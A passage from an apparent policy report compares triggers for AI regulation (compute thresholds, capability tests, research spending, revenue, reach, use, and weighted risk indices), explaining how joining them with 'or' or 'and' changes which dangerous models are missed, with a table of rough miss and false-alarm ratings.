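A law can join two triggers with "or", so that it covers a model that meets either, or with "and", so that it covers only a model that meets both. Suppose a compute threshold misses 60 of 100 dangerous models and another trigger misses 50. Joined with "or", they miss only the models that both would miss, which could be anywhere from 10 to 50. Joined with "and", they miss every model that either would miss, which could be anywhere from 60 to 100.

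The gain from joining two triggers with "or" therefore depends on whether they miss different models. Compute and research spending mostly miss the same ones, because a group with ten chips has little of either. Compute and capability tests miss different ones, because a test can catch an efficient open model below the compute threshold, while the threshold can catch a private model that nobody outside has tested. The American states join compute and revenue with "and" for their heaviest duties, which removes false alarms but cannot reduce misses.

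Several writers propose pairing a compute threshold with alternative triggers, any one of which would be enough. According to Transformer, versions of California's SB 1047 covered models that exceeded a level of compute or a training cost, or that had abilities similar to those of models at that level of compute. Transformer calls the last clause "a bit of a fudge" but says such a fast-moving industry sometimes needs one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a single model above 10^26 FLOP, or one costing $100 million in compute, could bring all of a developer's risky activities under supervision, as a step toward a fully developer-based rule.

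Hooker would go further and build an index of risk in which compute is one measure among several. Annex XIII is a loose version of this, since it lists criteria without weighting them. An index can adapt to a subject, for example by giving training data more weight for biology models, but a simple average can give the most dangerous models low scores. Suppose a regulator scores models from 0 to 10 on compute, users, autonomy, general benchmarks and a test of weapons knowledge. A small biology-trained model that scores 10 on weapons and 1 on everything else averages 2.8. A popular, harmless assistant that scores 1 on weapons and 6 on everything else averages 5. To avoid this, the rule should cover any model with a very high score on a dangerous ability, whatever its average.

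### How the triggers score

The table rates each trigger against a fixed danger of the kind in the state laws. For models arriving in a given way, the first word in each cell gives the share of dangerous ones the trigger would miss, and the second gives the share of harmless ones it would single out. The ratings are rough judgements that assume thresholds of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, $1 billion of research spending, $500 million of revenue and 45 million users. Capability tests here mean quick tests of public models, full tests of the best scorers, and a duty on developers to report what they find.

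| Trigger | Better algorithms | Heavy inference | Small or derived models | New way of learning | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | High / low | High / low | Covers large runs only, and fewer dangerous models each year |
| Capability tests | Low / low | Medium / low | Medium / low | Medium / low | Tests do not depend on compute, but may allow too little reasoning, come too late or never reach private models |
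| Research spending | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | High / medium | High / medium | Covers everything a large firm makes, however small, and nothing a newcomer makes |
| Revenue | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | High / medium | High / medium | As for spending, but also misses rich laboratories without sales |
| Reach | High / low | High / low | High / low | High / low | Applies after release, and an attacker needs only one account |
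| Use | High / high | High / high | High / high | High / high | Careful users file the paperwork and attackers do not |
| Weighted index | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | High / medium | An average can hide one extreme ability, and a new kind of system may fit none of the measures |
| Compute or capability tests | Low / medium | Low / medium | Medium / low | Medium / low | Each catches models that the other misses |
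| Compute or research spending | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | High / medium | High / medium | Both miss small newcomers |
| Compute or revenue | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | High / medium | High / medium | Both miss small newcomers |
| Compute and revenue | High / low | High / low | High / low | High / low | A model escapes if it fails either condition |
| Compute or reach | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | High / low | High / low | Reach adds popular services, few of them catastrophic |
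| Compute or use | Medium / high | Medium / high | High / high | High / high | Use adds paperwork without catching attackers |
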